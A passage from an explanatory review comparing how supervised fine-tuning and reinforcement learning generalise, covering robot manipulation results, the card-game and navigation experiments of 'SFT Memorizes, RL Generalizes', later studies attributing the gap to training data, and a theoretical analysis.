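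They also tested whether more varied images could explain the improvement. On the pick-and-place task, their full method succeeded 81.3% of the time, compared with 10.9% for a policy trained in a simulator with heavily randomised textures. But that policy had no real demonstrations, and their own method managed only 6.3% without them, so most of the difference probably comes from the real data. A fairer comparison used video augmentation to create 1,000 altered copies of the real demonstrations. This gave 67.2%, no better than the 71.9% from the original demonstrations alone. The altered copies show the same movements in new surroundings, so they add no examples of how to recover from a missed grasp.

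The results are weaker evidence about how well policies follow instructions. In one task, the robot had to push whichever of three cubes the instruction named by colour. After reinforcement learning, π0.5 succeeded only 18.3% of the time. A robot that reliably pushed a cube chosen at random would succeed 33% of the time, so π0.5 must often have failed at the movement itself.

### A new colour and a new rule

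Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested both changed appearance and changed rules on the same tasks. They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a vision-language model that outputs text instead of motor commands.

In the card game, the model receives four cards and must write an equation that uses each number once and equals 24. The prompt states the rule for face cards. In training, a jack, queen or king counts as 10. In the rule test, they count as 11, 12 and 13. Suppose the cards are a king, 5, 4 and 2. Under the training rule, 10 + 4 + 5 × 2 = 24 is a correct answer. Under the new rule, the king is worth 13, and the model could write 13 + 5 + 4 + 2 = 24. In the visual test, the model trains on black cards and is tested on red ones. The rule stays the same, so the same equations remain correct.

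The other task is to follow a route through real city streets. In training, the model chooses compass directions such as "north". In the rule test, it has to choose relative directions such as "left". For example, if it is facing east and needs to go north, it must choose "left". The visual test keeps the training rule but uses a different city.

All the models began with some SFT. Chu and colleagues then gave one model more SFT and trained another with PPO. In the PPO version, a program checked each answer and returned a reward and written feedback, and the model could try again. The table shows results under the new rules. The card game figures are success rates, and the navigation figures are the share of individual steps that were correct.

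| Task | Before further training | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Reinforcement learning improved performance under every new rule, while further supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reduced it. Chu and colleagues report the same contrast for the visual changes. On a standard version of the navigation test, their reinforcement learning method raised the best published success rate from 44.0% to 77.8%.

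The design separates a visual change from a rule change well, but its comparison of training methods is harder to interpret. The rule in the prompt never changed during training, so a model could ignore it and still answer every training problem correctly. Training therefore did not determine how the model would respond to a new rule. At the start, the model already chose the right relative direction in 80.8% of steps when it navigated from text. The fall to 1.3% shows that SFT removed this existing ability, rather than failing to teach a new one.

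The title's claim that reinforcement learning generalises also needs qualification. In the card game, it raised the success rate under the new rule by only 3 or 4 percentage points, and the model still failed in about 85% of games. Chu and colleagues found that allowing more attempts with feedback improved generalisation, so part of the benefit may come from adapting during an episode.

### Whether the data explain the difference

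Later studies question whether SFT itself is to blame, rather than the data used for it. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of the failure to fixed prompts. When every training example states the same rule in the same words, a model can learn to ignore that part of the prompt. Varying the prompts during SFT gave strong generalisation to new instructions in the card game and in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Demonstrations with written reasoning helped with harder problems, such as five cards instead of four. With both changes, SFT matched or surpassed reinforcement learning on these tests.

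This is good evidence that SFT can produce a model that follows new rules, but it doesn't show that SFT and RL generalise equally well from the same data, because varied prompts supply information that Chu and colleagues' fixed prompts lacked. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also explains the gap in terms of the data, and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow it.

The examples used for SFT can still affect how well a model generalises after reinforcement learning. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compared models trained on varied or similar worked solutions before the same reinforcement learning. The SFT problems had difficulty levels 1 to 5, reinforcement learning went up to 10, and the tests went up to 15. With eight attempts per problem, varied solutions raised the share of problems one model solved by 16.9 percentage points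 in environments that SFT had not included. The advantage also held for problems harder than any in training. A comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning can therefore depend on which examples the model was trained on before either one.

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) analyses theoretically when SFT should succeed. In its simplified model, a problem has K solution methods, and a test may require a different mix of methods from training. SFT reproduces the methods that are common in its examples, while reinforcement learning explores and learns a more balanced mix. The paper proves that, after reinforcement learning, the error on any new mix shrinks at least as fast as 1/K³ as K grows. SFT has the same guarantee only for methods that make up at least 1/log K of the training answers.

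That condition is strict when there are many methods. With K = 100 and natural logarithms, a method must make up about 22% of the answers to qualify, so at most four of the 100 can. The theorem doesn't prove that SFT fails on the rest, and real reinforcement learning may explore less evenly than in the simplified model. But it may explain why a large set of demonstrations can still be a poor guide to new situations if nearly all of them solve the task in the same few ways.
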